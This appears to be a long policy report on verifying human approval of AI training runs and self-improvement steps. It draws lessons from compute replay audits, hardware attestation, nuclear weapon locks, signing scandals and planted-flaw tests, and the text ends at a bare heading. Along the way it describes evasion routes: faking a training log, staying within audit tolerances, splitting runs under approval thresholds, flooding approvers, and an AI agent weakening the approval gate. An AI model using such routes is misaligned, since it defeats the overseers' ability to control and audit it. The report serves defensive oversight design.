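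If the company used an unapproved reward throughout the 144 hours of run 417, checking any one of those hours should expose it. If it used the reward for only 14 of them, a random sample of ten hours would include at least one of the 14 about 65 per cent of the time, and checking the sample would take 7 per cent of the run's compute. Sampling twenty hours would raise the chance to 89 per cent and the compute to 14 per cent. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method for fine-tuning that takes less compute, in which the company commits to hashes at the boundaries between blocks of a model's layers. The auditor can then recheck a few layers over a few steps.

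Rounding makes the comparison harder. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and training carries the small differences forward.

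The auditor can allow for this by accepting results that are close enough. *OVIG* (2026) sets the limit by measuring how much honest runs differ. But a cheater can stay just inside the limit every time. Each repeated hour begins from a checkpoint the company supplied, so a drift of one unit per hour could add up to 144 units without failing any check. *ReplayAudit* (2026) therefore requires the repeated calculation to match the original bit for bit.

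Exact repetition can slow training. *DASH* (2026) reports that forcing chips to give identical results can cut throughput by up to 37.9 per cent. If that applied to the whole of run 417, six days would become nearly ten. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a training run built so that outsiders can audit all of it, was about five times slower than standard software on six servers. But the slowdown is shrinking, and some developers accept it for their own reasons, such as finding faults. DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a project that made reinforcement learning, which run 417 uses, fully reproducible.

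Using a different type of chip from the trainer's gives the auditor a further mismatch in results. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer logged its rounding decisions and the auditor copied them, which gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA chip. The largest models tested were tiny by current standards.

A determined company could also cheat in the code. Baker and colleagues describe a "training" program that merely copies finished weights from a file labelled as data, so rerunning it would reproduce every checkpoint. Auditors can read the code to look for this, and can require a random data order that the company could not have known in advance. Random ordering is a weaker defence for run 417, because using a timestamp receipt as the random seed can fix the order of the tasks but not the model's attempts at them.

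### What exists in 2026

A company could buy only some of these tools today. The closest thing to a working approval record for training is *AIBoMGen* (2026), a platform that signs a record of each training job. It handles small classification and regression tasks and signs every record with a single key that the platform holds, so the signature cannot show who approved the job.

| Technique | Status | Basis |
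|---|---|---|
| Signed report on an AI chip's firmware | On sale | H100, as examined by Gu and colleagues |
| Protected environment across several AI chips | On sale | Blackwell systems |
| Signed record of a training job | Prototype | *AIBoMGen* |
| Approval tied to a hardware report | Demonstration on an imitation security chip | Sokolov |
| Re-running sampled segments | Prototypes | *ReplayAudit*, *OVIG* |
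| Exactly repeatable training of a frontier model | Reported in use | DeepSeek-V4 |
| Chips that require a signature for each workload | Proposed; two to five years away, by a 2025 estimate | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Several parties jointly authorizing a training run | Proposed; "No prototype exists" | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

### When the suspect owns the chips

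In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks on trusted execution environments, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In both, the attacker fits a device between a server's memory modules and their slots and uses it to extract secrets from the protected area. If those secrets included a key that signs reports, the attacker could produce a valid-looking report for software that never ran.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in guarded data centres are better protected because an attacker has to reach them physically. That reassures a customer renting computers from a cloud provider, but it does not help a regulator checking run 417, because the guards work for the company. Chip makers generally don't claim that their designs resist physical attacks. Opening the AI chip is much harder and could well destroy it, but Gu and colleagues point out that breaking the protected environment on the ordinary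 processor also undermines the AI chip's protection.

The value of a hardware report depends on who might want to forge it. An AI agent cannot plug a device into a memory slot, and neither can a researcher without access to the data centre, so the report is good evidence that neither of them started the run without signed approval. Managers could order the tampering, but they would need technicians to do it and keep quiet. Regulators could make this riskier with tamper-evident seals and surprise inspections. The report is weaker evidence against tampering by a state, which has more time, more specialists and more power over the people involved.

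A foreign verifier also has to decide whether to trust the manufacturer. If an American laboratory sent China reports from its NVIDIA chips, China would be relying on an American company's certificates. The United States would have the same problem with reports from Huawei's AI chips, for which Huawei has also announced or built protected computing.

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are robust enough for agreements between states. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing and related security technologies. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but not those in the silicon, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Still, they acknowledge that existing features might prove secure enough.

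### What the signature leaves out

Even with perfect chips, the evidence about the approver extends only to the device that holds their key. Birkholz and colleagues explain that with a security key or passkey, the device, not the server, checks the person's fingerprint or PIN. The server receives evidence only that a genuine device accepted someone as its owner.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes using such devices to approve the actions of AI agents. Each record would show whether the agent acted under a standing permission or a person approved that specific action. In the second case, it would also include the person's signature over the action's hash. An auditor of run 417 could then tell whether a person had signed the new reward or only given general permission to change rewards. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, examined ten systems for running agents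 and found none that produces an approval record an outsider could verify.

Pollishetty and Cargill also tested their own, stricter design against flooding, in which an attacker sends so many requests that the approver eventually agrees to a bad one. The attack worked 45 to 60 per cent of the time. The approver was simulated, so the rate for real people may differ, but each bad approval would have been properly signed.

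The chips check the signature against the file's hash, and the result of that check cannot depend on what the approver thought of the file. Even if the chips rejected any signature made within an hour of the proposal's timestamp, this would prove only that an hour had passed, not that the approver had spent it reviewing the file.

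## What do nuclear weapon locks and the two-person rule teach?

Chips that run only signed jobs are still a proposal, but since the 1960s the United States has had nuclear weapons that nobody can arm without a code. It also requires people to work on those weapons in pairs. Both controls are decades old, but for some of that time they were mostly formalities.

### How a permissive action link works

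A permissive action link (PAL) is a device in or on a nuclear weapon that stops anyone from arming or launching it until they enter the correct code, according to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. The troops who guard the weapon do not normally have the code, and a higher headquarters sends it when it authorizes use. In a design from 1961, a switch deep inside the weapon kept the arming circuit broken until the right signal reached it through a cable.

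The early electromechanical locks took four digits, so someone who tried one of the 10,000 combinations every five seconds would get through them all in about 14 hours. Later types lock the user out after a few wrong attempts. If a six-digit lock allowed five attempts, a guesser would have five chances in a million. The most recent type listed by Nuclear Weapon Archive takes 12 digits. Even so, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) claims only that such locks "delay" a deliberate unauthorized detonation.

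In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered locks for all US nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for allied forces. An attached memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims: to stop a single deranged person, to meet legal and political requirements for US control, to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and to make a seized weapon useless. Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop the deranged person and would deter the troops. He wrote that stopping someone who had seized a weapon would require the weapon to destroy itself when anyone tried to bypass the lock.

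Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the combination. If necessary, the American officer guarding the weapon could hold it, and the weapon would be as ready to fire as before. The lock could therefore provide strict control or almost none, depending on who had the combination.

### Two people, each able to catch the other

The two-person rule covers everything people do around a weapon, including maintenance and transport. At least two people must be present whenever anyone has authorized access. Both must have passed a reliability screening that includes a background investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview. Both must also know the task well enough to detect a wrong or unauthorized act.

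The crews that launch Minuteman missiles, the long-range missiles the United States keeps in underground silos, follow a strict version of this rule. They keep what they need to authenticate an order in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. The slots for the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the crew must first enable the missile with a code from outside and then cast a "launch vote". A launch normally requires votes from two crews.

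The two-person rule is stricter than requiring two signatures because both people must know the task. In run 417, a manager who approved only the use of 4,000 chips would not qualify as the second person, since they could not have noticed anything wrong with the new reward.

### Eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off deciding whether to fit them with PALs until it had a feasibility report, according to the archive entry for the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The launch centres did get a panel for entering an unlock code. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, wrote that when he was a launch officer in the early 1970s the code was eight zeros, and every crew knew it. Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, worried more about a lock delaying a wartime launch than about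 an unauthorized launch. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, believed he had personally made sure the locks were installed. When Blair told him about the zeros, he said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

The Air Force denied the story when the House Armed Services Committee asked about it, replying that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) answered with Air Force documents. The 1973 technical manual required crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. Strategic Air Command's history for 1977 describes removing the enable code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability". The checklist of March 1978 is the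 first to include an unlock code.

These documents do not record what each crew dialled, and the Air Force may have meant that eight zeros amounted to no code. Either way, the documents support Blair's claim that crews before 1977 could launch without receiving a code from anyone.

The lock itself worked. By Blair's account, the missiles would not have accepted a launch command with any other number on the panel, and the crews' checklist included a step to make sure nobody had dialled one by accident. An inspector who tried a wrong code would have seen the system block the launch and might have been satisfied.

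Blair also says that crews routinely slept on duty, in breach of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force ignored it. For years the code was also common knowledge among the crews. The command introduced real codes in 1977 because it wanted a smaller crew force and planned to officially let one officer nap.

### Weapons without codes, and officers who cheated

Britain's air-dropped nuclear bombs had no such code. The BBC's *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that, until the Royal Air Force retired the last of them in the late 1990s, a key like a bicycle lock's was enough to arm one. Britain relied on discipline and the chain of command. Nobody is known to have armed one without orders, but one country's experience with a rare event can't show that trust works as well as a coded lock.

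In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that missile officers had cheated on a proficiency test. KCRW's *Cheating Scandal Rocks Air Force Nuclear Missile Crews* reported that 34 of them lost access to the launch controls. Investigators found the cheating while looking into illegal drugs. When officers retook the test under close supervision, they averaged 95.5 per cent, according to the Council for Livable World's *Cheating Scandals*. A former officer said people cheated because promotion depended on perfect scores. In a *Time* report quoted by Mladenka and Wilson (2014), another recalled commanders saying that those who worked alone would never be promoted.

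Most of these officers probably knew their jobs, but their test records were worthless as evidence of it because nobody could tell an honest 95 from a copied 100. An AI company could have the same problem if it certified its approvers by exam and then tied their careers to the scores.

### A lock prevents, a record proves

A lock acts before an event and may leave no record of it, while a record helps only afterwards. A lock on all the company's chips would block an unapproved run that a log would miss, but an auditor could not use the lock a year later to find out who approved a particular run or why.

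If a lock prevents anyone from starting a run without a secret key, a run that starts shows that someone with the key agreed. This inference is only as reliable as the key's secrecy. A Minuteman launch in 1973, for example, would not have proved that anyone had approved it. A verifier who relies on a lock therefore also needs records of who held the keys, who could copy them, and when they changed.

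A lock also does not restrain the person who legitimately holds the code. The president alone can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and Blair (2018) warned that a false alarm could push a president into hastily ordering retaliation. Crews checking that order would find its codes genuine, because a lock opens for a nominal approval as well as for a substantive one. In 1975 the Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked what checks existed against unauthorized launch orders.

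### What a foreign state could verify

No state is publicly known to have tested another's arming codes. The United States offered to share PAL technology with the Soviet Union as early as 1971, but Moscow was not interested. Even if it had accepted, a shared design would have helped the Soviet Union build locks but would not have shown the Americans whether it used them.

The closest public example is the January 1994 agreement by the United States and Russia to stop targeting each other with strategic missiles by 30 May. Critics objected that neither side could check this and that both could retarget quickly, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers Confusing Detargeting Pledge* (1997). Blair told a congressional subcommittee that retargeting a Russian missile took ten seconds, and the Russian general who had commanded the missiles conceded that neither country could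 verify the other's targeting (Congressional Record (1997)). The congressman who cited them opposed the president's claims about the pledge, but supporters of such a pledge would have trouble answering the point about time, because a missile could be retargeted before an inspector had left the site.

McNamara ran the Pentagon and was wrong about his own locks. A foreign inspector would have known far less than he did.

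AI approval keys could be easier for outsiders to verify than PAL codes. A foreign state could check the signature on run 417 without learning the private key, whereas nobody can demonstrate a PAL code without revealing it. The state would still have to rely on the company's claim about who held the key.

### Two-person control in an AI laboratory

The weights are the part of an AI laboratory most like a weapon, because they are a definite object that a company can keep in one guarded place. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its stricter security measures included two-party authorization for access to model weights. For run 417, the storage system could release the starting checkpoint only after two people had signed for it and named the run, so an agent that had stolen one researcher's credentials could not fetch the checkpoint to train on.

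The storage control also covers a weakness in the scheduler's check, which controls only the company's machines. If someone copies the weights to other machines, the scheduler can't require signatures there. Blair's missile panel had a similar limit. Computer security researcher Steven Bellovin (2004) pointed out in *The secret code is 00000000* that the panel was not a PAL. It controlled the missile, whereas a PAL sits inside the warhead and still protects it if someone carries the warhead away.

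Large runs could need several keys as well. The company might give keys to a research lead, a member of a separate safety team and the head of computing, and require any two. But the research lead and the head of computing could then start run 417 even if only one of them understood the reward. The nuclear rule would require both to understand it.

A second signer also adds less than it seems to if they defer to the first. Suppose two reviewers would each miss the faked-answers problem one time in five. If they work independently, both miss it one time in 25. If the second usually trusts the first, the figure is closer to one in five, yet the log contains two signatures either way. An AI reviewer should not count as the second person, especially if it runs on the same model that proposed the change and is likely to miss the same problems.

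A Department of Defense directive, since replaced, barred people with "Sigma 14" access from serving on two-person teams with access to a weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how someone might detonate a weapon without authorization. This rule is also worth copying in a laboratory, where the equivalent would be to bar the engineers who maintain the scheduler's signature check from signing for runs.

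An auditor of such a gate should first submit an unsigned job to check that the gate rejects it. The Minuteman panel would have passed that test even with its code set to eight zeros, so the auditor should also ask for a list of every person and program that can use each key, which is more useful. A key shared by a whole team, or an automated account that signs whatever it receives, weakens the gate in the same way that the all-zero code weakened the panel.

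### Where the comparison fails

The United States has a few thousand warheads, which it can number and count. A locked warhead is unusable until someone enters the code, and arming it is a single act. A model in training, by contrast, is useful long before the run ends, and developers improve it through many changes, most of them small.

This makes a threshold easy to avoid. Suppose every run above 100,000 chip-hours needs two keys. Run 417 uses 576,000, but the company, or an agent with permission to start smaller jobs, could split it into six runs of 96,000, each starting from the previous run's last checkpoint. None would need a second key, and the final model would be much the same. The company could prevent this by adding up the chip-hours along each chain of checkpoints. But some improvements, such as better tools or instructions for an agent, need no large run, so the limit would never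 apply to them.

How often people must approve something also matters. Missile crews practise with codes but have never received a real launch order, and crews have still fallen asleep on duty. A laboratory with 400 self-improvement steps in a quarter would have far more to approve, with 800 signatures needed under a two-person rule, and people who sign several times a day start to do it out of habit.

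The main difference from nuclear weapons is that an AI system may help build its own lock. Where AI writes most of a company's code, that code may include the scheduler, the program that decides whether the AI system's own proposals can run. An agent might weaken this control without bad intentions, for example by removing a slow check when asked to make jobs launch faster.

The Pentagon reissued its four nuclear safety and control standards to integrate cybersecurity, having left them unchanged in substance since 1960, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*. An AI laboratory can't leave its software unchanged for decades, but the gate that checks approval signatures can be a few hundred lines long and need changing only once or twice a year. Two people can read that much code properly, and having people write all of it would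 cost the laboratory little.

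## How can an auditor tell whether the approver understood the change?

An auditor has to examine how the researcher worked, or question them directly, to find out whether they understood the new reward in run 417, because neither a log nor a lock can show this. In the American mortgage and health insurance industries, lawyers and journalists have caught people signing documents they hadn't read. In both cases, much of the evidence was arithmetic showing that nobody could have read so many documents in the hours available.

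### Four hundred documents a day

In 2010, 22 US states required a lender to go to court before taking a borrower's home. The lender supported its claim with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the debt. At GMAC Mortgage, the person who signed was often Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team of 14. A homeowner's lawyer questioned him under oath that June.

In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan said he received about 400 documents a day. He checked the figures, the due date and the borrower's name against the company's computer system, but did not know whether anything else in an affidavit was true. He didn't check that the exhibits were attached, and he kept no log of what he signed. His staff took the papers to a notary without him.

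Stephan also estimated that he spent five to ten minutes on each affidavit. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take more than 33 hours, but an eight-hour day allowed him only 72 seconds for each. Not all 400 were affidavits of this kind, so he may have spent five minutes on some, but that would have left even less time for the others.

Other signers were just as quick. A OneWest Bank employee testified that she spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document, according to ProPublica's *Read the depositions that sparked the foreclosure scandal*. A Wells Fargo employee signed 300 to 500 documents a day and checked only her own name and title, according to AP's *Testimony won't stop foreclosures at Wells Fargo* (2010).

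The banks replied that the facts in the affidavits were correct even if the signers hadn't checked them. GMAC called the matter a "procedural error", according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Examining the Consequences of Mortgage Irregularities for Financial Stability and Foreclosure Mitigation* (2010). Bank of America halted foreclosure sales in all 50 states, then announced ten days later that it had finished its review in 23 of them and would go ahead with affidavits in 102,000 cases. An AI company could likewise defend a nominal approval of run 417 by pointing out that the model turned out fine, but the outcome doesn't determine whether the company followed its approval rule.

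Stephan testified that he was following GMAC's procedures, so an auditor who finds a careless approver should ask what the company had told that person to do. Reuters later identified at least six people who had each signed thousands more mortgage documents in the preceding months, even though they were already known for signing documents they had not read.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system called PXDX, in which an algorithm flagged claims where the test did not match the diagnosis. Former employees said the doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds. Many states require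 a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

Cigna called the ProPublica report "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It later said the report contained factual errors, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. Plaintiffs in a class action cite the 1.2 seconds as evidence that Cigna did not assess claims individually, according to Akin Gump's *Cigna Faces Class Action Lawsuit Regarding Automated Claims Decisions* (2023).

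Cigna had collected the damaging numbers itself and sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases. One doctor had rejected 121,000 in two months. An AI company may well keep similar figures on how quickly its researchers clear proposals. An auditor should ask for them, since managers have less reason to falsify a number they use to run the business than one they collect only for inspectors.

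### What time, comments and refusals can show

Review time can help an auditor spot an approval given without real review, but it can't confirm that the approver understood the change, and researchers who know that auditors check it may leave files open on purpose. Even a one-minute review of run 417 could be innocent if the researcher had spent the week discussing the new reward with colleagues, so the auditor should ask for evidence of those discussions before drawing a conclusion.

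An auditor can use the decision log alone to estimate the most time an approver could have spent on each proposal. A researcher who signs 60 proposals in an eight-hour day has an average of eight minutes for each if they do nothing else. They may have read some of them earlier in the week, but over a month the reading still has to fit into their working hours.

Written comments were better evidence when they took effort to write. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that academic reviewers should largely disregard a paper's prose because AI can now supply competent prose on demand. Approval comments have the same weakness, since a researcher can ask an AI system for three thoughtful questions about the reward and paste them into the file. A comment that changed the proposal is stronger evidence. If the researcher asked for a check on faked answers and the agent's next version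 included one, the review at least had an effect, even if the objection wasn't the researcher's own idea.

Refusals can be as mechanical as approvals. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors refused whatever the algorithm had marked for refusal. A researcher who rejects every proposal that an AI reviewer flags, and accepts the rest, would have a healthy refusal rate without judging any of the proposals. An auditor would learn more from how often the researcher overruled the AI reviewer, in either direction. But a researcher who never overrules a very good AI reviewer may simply agree with it.

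### Reviewers' comments in open-source AI projects

Companies rarely publish their code-review records, but open-source projects do. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 software projects from 224 organisations that develop AI, using 54,000 to 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They identified AI-written changes by traces such as the signature line that some tools add. Other tools leave no trace, so the 17 per cent of changes they identified as AI-written in the final quarter is a minimum.

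The study excluded 42 accounts that had each submitted 300 or more changes in at least one quarter, probably with automation, and the table covers the remaining changes. The last two columns come from dividing the study's monthly totals.

| Changes | Share that a second person reviewed | Comments per 1,000 lines | Lines per reviewed change | Comments per reviewed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 77% | 3.96 | 366 | 1.45 |
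| June 2026, no AI detected | 79% | 1.82 | 603 | 1.10 |
| June 2026, AI detected | 71% | 1.44 | 772 | 1.11 |

The share of changes reviewed stayed at roughly 80 per cent where the study detected no AI use. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, though this gap disappears when projects with more contributors count for more. For the 42 high-volume accounts, the share fell from about half to 20 per cent. Comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of the early-2024 rate without detected AI use and 36 per cent with it.

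Most of that fall came from longer changes. Reviewers wrote only about a quarter fewer comments on each change, but each change had 1.6 to 2.1 times as many lines. Reviewers may be paying less attention to each line, or the extra lines may need less, since the count includes automatically generated files. AI reviewers may also be catching minor problems that people used to comment on. The study supports the concern that human review is not keeping up with the volume of code, but it can't show what any reviewer understood. Developers at frontier laboratories may work differently from those in the study.

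There is similar concern inside companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a longitudinal study of one enterprise's "2x" mandate, refers to the same bottleneck in its title.

Relying on AI can also leave people with less understanding of what they are reviewing. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a new programming library with or without access to AI. Those who used it scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without AI, and they did not finish the task significantly faster, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). Developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. The experiment was small and concerned learning, so an expert who approves changes in a familiar field may lose less. But a researcher who knows the new reward only from an agent's summary is in much the same position as the developers who delegated. Bodkin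 and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### The oral examination

Bodkin and colleagues propose questioning people directly in what they call a comprehension audit. It resembles the oral defence of a doctoral thesis and has four main stages.

1. **Selection.** Auditors who work inside the laboratory follow its code changes, experiments and upcoming approvals. They pick some pieces of work at random and others because they are important, new or show warning signs, such as a falling rate of comments. They study the work before telling anyone they have chosen it.
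2. **Short notice.** The auditors notify the team and hold the meeting within a fixed period, too short for anyone to catch up on what they didn't understand. If the team misses the deadline, the work goes on hold as if it had failed, so stalling gains nothing.
3. **Examination.** For up to about 90 minutes, the people responsible explain what the change does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse them or to produce answers. They have to say if an answer depends on something they learned after the approval.
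4. **Grade.** The team passes, passes on condition that it fixes a gap, or fails. It can appeal to a review board.

The audit sets three depths of understanding, none of which requires people to understand everything about a model, because nobody does. Each is shown here with questions an auditor might ask about run 417.

| Depth | What it covers | Question about run 417 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, how the team did the work | How much reward does a program get if it has seven of the ten answers written into it? |
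| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | On which tasks did the model improve in the morning trial? |
| Limited | The model's internal workings, root causes of its behaviour | None beyond what the field in general understands |

A researcher who had thought about the change would quickly answer the first question by saying that the program gets 0.7. They could also say whether they had added a check or decided to accept the risk.

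Follow-up questions matter more than the opening ones. In a case invented by Bodkin and colleagues, a team has built software that runs many training experiments and automatically promotes the best model. The team leader describes the design fluently and says the software leaves unfinished experiments out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see where it does so, a colleague finds that the software instead fills in the missing scores with average ones, so an unfinished experiment could win. The team fails, even though a colleague had reviewed every change and all the usual measures looked healthy.

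In a second invented case, an engineer can't explain an odd test result, but he can say what he checked and why he moved on. When the auditor presses him, he admits a flaw in his reasoning. He still passes, because the audit tests whether people understand their work, not whether they judged it well. Likewise, in run 417, a researcher could understand the risk of faked answers, accept it unwisely and still have given a substantive approval.

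After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the failed work, including internal use for testing, until the team has fixed the problem. If failures recur, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything. By the time an auditor examines run 417, other runs may have started from its final checkpoint, so the company would need the chain of checkpoint hashes in its log to find out what to pause.

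The audit also has a gap as a check on the approval rule, because it only requires somebody on the team to understand each important aspect. That is sensible for collaborative research, but a team can pass when a colleague answers every question about the new reward and the researcher who signed can't answer any, even though the approval was nominal. An auditor checking approvals should require the signer to attend and answer first. The auditor should also ask what would have happened if the signer had refused, since the audit doesn't test whether they were free to refuse.

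### How many audits are enough

Suppose a fraction f of a company's self-improvement steps would fail an audit, and the auditors pick steps at random. Each audit passes with probability 1 − f, so n audits all pass with probability (1 − f)^n. To have a chance p of finding at least one failure, the auditors need 1 − (1 − f)^n to be at least p. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

rounded up to a whole number. With a failure rate of 25 per cent and a 99 per cent chance of detection, n is 4.605 / 0.2877, or just over 16, so the auditors need 17. At a 10 per cent failure rate they need 44, and at 5 per cent they need 90. These numbers match the table that Bodkin and colleagues give.

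A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. If 40 of a company's 400 approvals in a quarter were nominal, 17 audits would still all pass about one time in six.

The formula also assumes that every nominal approval fails its audit. If half of the careless approvers answer well enough to pass, a true rate of nominal approvals of 10 per cent looks like 5 per cent, and the auditors need 90 audits instead of 44.

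Random audits are very unlikely to find a single bad approval. If a company takes 10,000 steps and one approval is nominal, 90 random audits have a 0.9 per cent chance of including it, and a 99 per cent chance would require auditing 9,900 steps. Bodkin and colleagues aim the audits at a general loss of understanding, which sampling can detect. To find an isolated bad approval, auditors need clues such as a very short review time or a change to a reward. They should still choose some audits at random, because steps chosen for looking suspicious can't show how common nominal approval is.

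The time audits take also limits the sample. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would occupy two full-time auditors for three months, or about 1,000 hours, and take about 150 hours of the laboratory's time. At that rate, 90 audits in a quarter would need about eight auditors with the expertise to question frontier researchers. The laboratory would spend about 600 hours, which is small for a company of that size.

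Even rare audits may improve approvals that nobody examines, because a researcher who might have to explain run 417 aloud has a reason to read the proposal before approving it. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

### Cramming, blame and friendly auditors

The most obvious way for an approver to cheat is to study the change after the audit notice arrives. To counter this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unscripted questions, and records from the time of the approval. These defences should work fairly well for a large system with thousands of lines of AI-written code. They are weaker for run 417, where the important change is one line and a specialist could learn what it does in an hour. For small changes, the auditor may learn more from the log and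 whatever the researcher wrote before signing.

People also cram because they fear the result. Bodkin and colleagues want a failed audit to have no effect on anyone's pay, discipline or performance review. But the failure still holds up a release, and everyone present knows who couldn't answer. The missile officers cheated on their tests because their careers depended on the scores, and a promise of no retaliation may not reassure a researcher whose team is about to miss a deadline.

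The audit could also blame people who never had a fair chance to understand what they signed. A researcher given 60 proposals a day would fail, even though the company set the workload. Bodkin and colleagues answer that the team shares responsibility and that an executive must be responsible for fixing the problem. This is reasonable if auditors also report how many approvals each person had to give. Otherwise the company could retrain the researcher and leave the workload unchanged.

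Auditors may prefer not to find failures. Internal auditors answer to managers who want the release to go ahead, and outside auditors may depend on the laboratory for fees or continued access. There are few leading laboratories, so an outside firm that loses one loses a large part of its market. Bodkin and colleagues think the best protection is a law requiring outside audits by auditors the laboratory doesn't choose. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but neither has promised to let them test what staff understand.

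Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a frontier laboratory, so its accuracy is unknown. In the proposed trial, two auditors would grade each team separately, with a target of at least 90 per cent agreement. Agreement would show that the grading is consistent, but both auditors could still be wrong. Bodkin and colleagues concede that finding no gaps could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audit couldn't detect when they didn't.

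The trial could distinguish between these explanations by including a few volunteers who had deliberately signed for a change without reading it. If the auditors passed most of them, a pass would be weak evidence that an approver understood the change. Planting flaws in the proposals would test approvers in a similar way, but when they sign rather than weeks later.

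## Do approvers catch flaws planted to test them?

A planted flaw tests approvers while they are still deciding, whereas an oral examination happens after they have signed, and they may have studied the change in the meantime. The tester mixes proposals containing known defects in with real proposals and counts how many of the defects the approver stops. The tester doesn't have to infer from review times or comments how careful the approver was, because what the approver should find is known in advance.

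Suppose that a month after run 417 the agent proposes adding a check for faked answers. It claims in its summary that programs with the answers written into them will now score zero. Before the proposal reaches the researcher, the tester deletes the line of code that calls the check. The researcher has a good chance of noticing the deletion if they read the code, but will sign the proposal if they read only the summary.

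### Threat images at airports

Many airports routinely run this kind of test. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag, and records whether the screener catches it. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. People also miss rare things more often than common ones, so the projected threats both help screeners and measure their performance. Under European Union rules, screeners who catch too few projected threats have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

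Airport baggage screeners catch most of the fake threats projected into their X-ray images as tests. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average catch rate of 88 per cent at one European airport, and rates of about 80 to 90 per cent in earlier studies. In the same paper, 51 screeners rated 600 of the test images and judged 34 per cent unrealistic, because the threat looked out of place or because no terrorist would have put it there. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners judged 65 per cent of the images unrealistic when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8 per cent when it was projected onto a bag.

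Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the catch rate probably overstates how often screeners would stop a real threat. The rate still ranks screeners reasonably well, since those who catch more projected threats also do better in a separate certification test.

### Errors in medical papers

Journal reviewers, the experts who judge a paper before publication, have caught planted errors much less often. In a 2008 study, Schroter and colleagues added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The journal had asked 607 reviewers to take part, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, and between 418 and 522 read each paper. On average, reviewers found between 2.58 and about 3 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30 per cent, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. The reviewers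 presumably knew they were in a study, which should have made them more careful.

Most of these reviewers had probably read the papers. In a trial of reviewer training at the same journal, reviewers took nearly two hours per paper on average, with or without the training. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined that trial with three others and found that training did not improve reviews, although the results varied widely.

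A missed flaw is therefore evidence of nominal approval but not proof, and it is weaker evidence when the flaw is harder to spot. Suppose 90 per cent of people who read both the claim of a 12-point gain and the metrics showing 4 would notice the mismatch. Someone who reads neither always misses it, so a miss is ten times as likely from a non-reader as from a reader. If careful readers catch a subtler flaw only 30 per cent of the time, a miss is only about 1.4 times as likely from a non-reader. An auditor looking for people who sign without reading should plant obvious flaws, while an auditor who wants to know how many bad changes get through needs flaws as hard to spot as real ones.

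### The Linux patches

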